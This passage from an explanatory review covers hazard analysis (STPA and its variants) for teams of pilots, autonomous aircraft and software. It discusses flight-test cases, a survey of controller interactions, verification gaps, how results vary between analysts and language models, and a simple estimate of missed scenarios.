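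Other researchers had already applied ordinary STPA to crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analysed a proposed flight test, Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. Runtime assurance software would correct the network's commands to avoid collisions and stay within a geofence. The test aircraft's own safety trips would switch off the experimental controls if they exceeded certain limits, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

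Four controllers could therefore affect one wingman, and their commands could be unsafe in combination. For example, the runtime assurance software might order a hard turn to avoid the lead aircraft, and the turn might exceed a safety trip's limit. The trip would then switch off collision avoidance mid-turn, and the safety pilot would have to finish the manoeuvre, even though the software and the trip had both worked as designed.

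STPA-Teaming applies to problems other than collisions. Bishop's thesis, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024), used it on aircraft that must keep narrow laser beams pointed at each other to communicate. Bishop found that poor coordination, as well as faulty components, could break the link.

### A survey of 101 interactions

To see how common the nine dynamics are, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions between controllers in aerospace systems. The interactions included people working with people, people with machines, and machines with machines. Some systems were in service, such as the F-16's ground collision avoidance, and others were prototypes or concepts, such as swarms of uncrewed aircraft.

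Each of the nine dynamics appeared in at least some designs, and systems not yet in service tended to show more of them. Neogi and colleagues conclude that regulators need accepted ways to analyse these dynamics before such aircraft enter service.

The sample was not representative because the researchers had found most of the systems in the literature on teaming, which is likely to overrepresent ambitious concepts relative to ordinary autopilots. Designers may also simplify a concept before they build it, so the aircraft that eventually fly could be less complicated than today's proposals. The survey is good evidence that engineers want to build such systems, but it can't show what share of future aircraft will have them.

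### Scenarios missing from the model

A hazard analysis can also improve a mathematical proof. Researchers at Iowa State University asked which design errors a program could miss when it verifies a model of the system. Their main warning, as Neogi and colleagues describe it, is that a successful check is no evidence that the system is safe in a dangerous scenario the model leaves out. For instance, the contract-based proofs for the air-taxi copilot could not show whether real pilots would answer its alerts.

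The Iowa State team developed STPA+, a method for finding such omissions before the proof begins. It looks for three sources of omissions, which the ridge example can illustrate.

| Source of the omission | How it could affect the ridge example |
|---|---|
| A wrongly defined safety constraint | The model requires the aircraft to clear the ridge but not to stay away from the crewed aircraft |
| A process model with the wrong limits | The model assumes that the pilot's display is never late |
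| An inadequately designed controller | The software has no rule for a lost radio link |

With the first omission, a model checker could correctly prove that the uncrewed aircraft always clears the ridge, even though the design would still allow it to climb into the crewed aircraft.

STPA+ makes such omissions less likely but can't rule them out, because somebody still has to think of each scenario. Neogi and colleagues accept that no process will identify every hazard in a complex system. They suggest introducing new kinds of human-machine teams first in work such as fighting wildfires or hurricane relief, where the people exposed to the unknown risk also stand to benefit most. Operators would collect data to detect trouble before it caused an accident.

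### How much depends on the analyst

Two competent teams can analyse the same aircraft and produce different lists of unsafe combinations. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applied STPA and two related methods to AI systems, notes that analysts have to judge where a system ends and what counts as a controller. It describes this reliance on judgement as normal for such methods, which let others inspect the judgements but do not remove the need for them.

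Harrington's thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), argues that analysts without much training in human factors may miss critical interactions between people and machines, and provides a process to help them. Those interactions are the main reason to do the analysis for a team of pilots and uncrewed aircraft.

The evidence that STPA is better than other methods varies in quality. Leveson and Thomas say that in many comparisons it found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. But they wrote the STPA handbook, and finding more scenarios doesn't necessarily make a method better. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods against a benchmark analysis, so they could count false alarms as well as hits. STPA had the highest hit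 rate and the best overall score. However, a different analyst used each method, so STPA's score may partly reflect the analyst's skill.

The same method can give very different results depending on the analyst. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) had five language models from different developers carry out STPA on an automatic braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The model that listed the most unsafe control actions averaged 183 per system, and the one that listed the fewest averaged 45. Their coverage differed less, at an average of 11.7 and 5.3 themes, and the first model also listed nearly twice as many actions per theme. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

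The work is also tiring, and a tired analyst may skip an unsafe combination. Wijayratne (2024), in *Unsafe Control Actions in the Time Domain*, reports that a Boeing flight-test team valued STPA but found that listing unsafe control actions "felt grueling" every time. The team began drawing timing diagrams to help generate them. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items can grow exponentially and make an analysis hard to finish.

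Researchers have nevertheless continued to use this and related methods. *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an STPA-Based Approach* (Poh, Leveson and Copeland, 2025) uses STPA to work out what has to be controlled for safe flight, then compares ways of dividing those duties between a pilot and automation. It helps to compare them early in design, because moving a duty on a diagram is much cheaper than moving it in a finished cockpit.

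A related method, STPA-Coordination, examines nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication and predictability. Pennington (2024), in *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy*, applied it to an air-combat mission with human and autonomous wingmen. The analysis produced 290 loss scenarios and causes, and 83 points for designers to consider.

Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, used STPA-Coordination on a Norwegian military course. Trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between two jobs, directing the mission and handling the vehicles. They sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from an equal, particularly when switching jobs, and this delayed their work. The researchers recommended that the display make each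 person's authority clearer.

This is useful evidence that real operators get confused over authority, but weaker evidence that the method can predict such confusion, because the researchers had seen the coordination problems on the course before analysing them.

Two teams can check a hazard analysis by working separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 60 dangerous scenarios, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, there are about 100 in total. Together the teams found 80, so about 20 remain that neither noticed. This estimate assumes that every scenario is equally easy to find. The real number is probably higher, because a scenario that one team misses is often hard for the other to find too.
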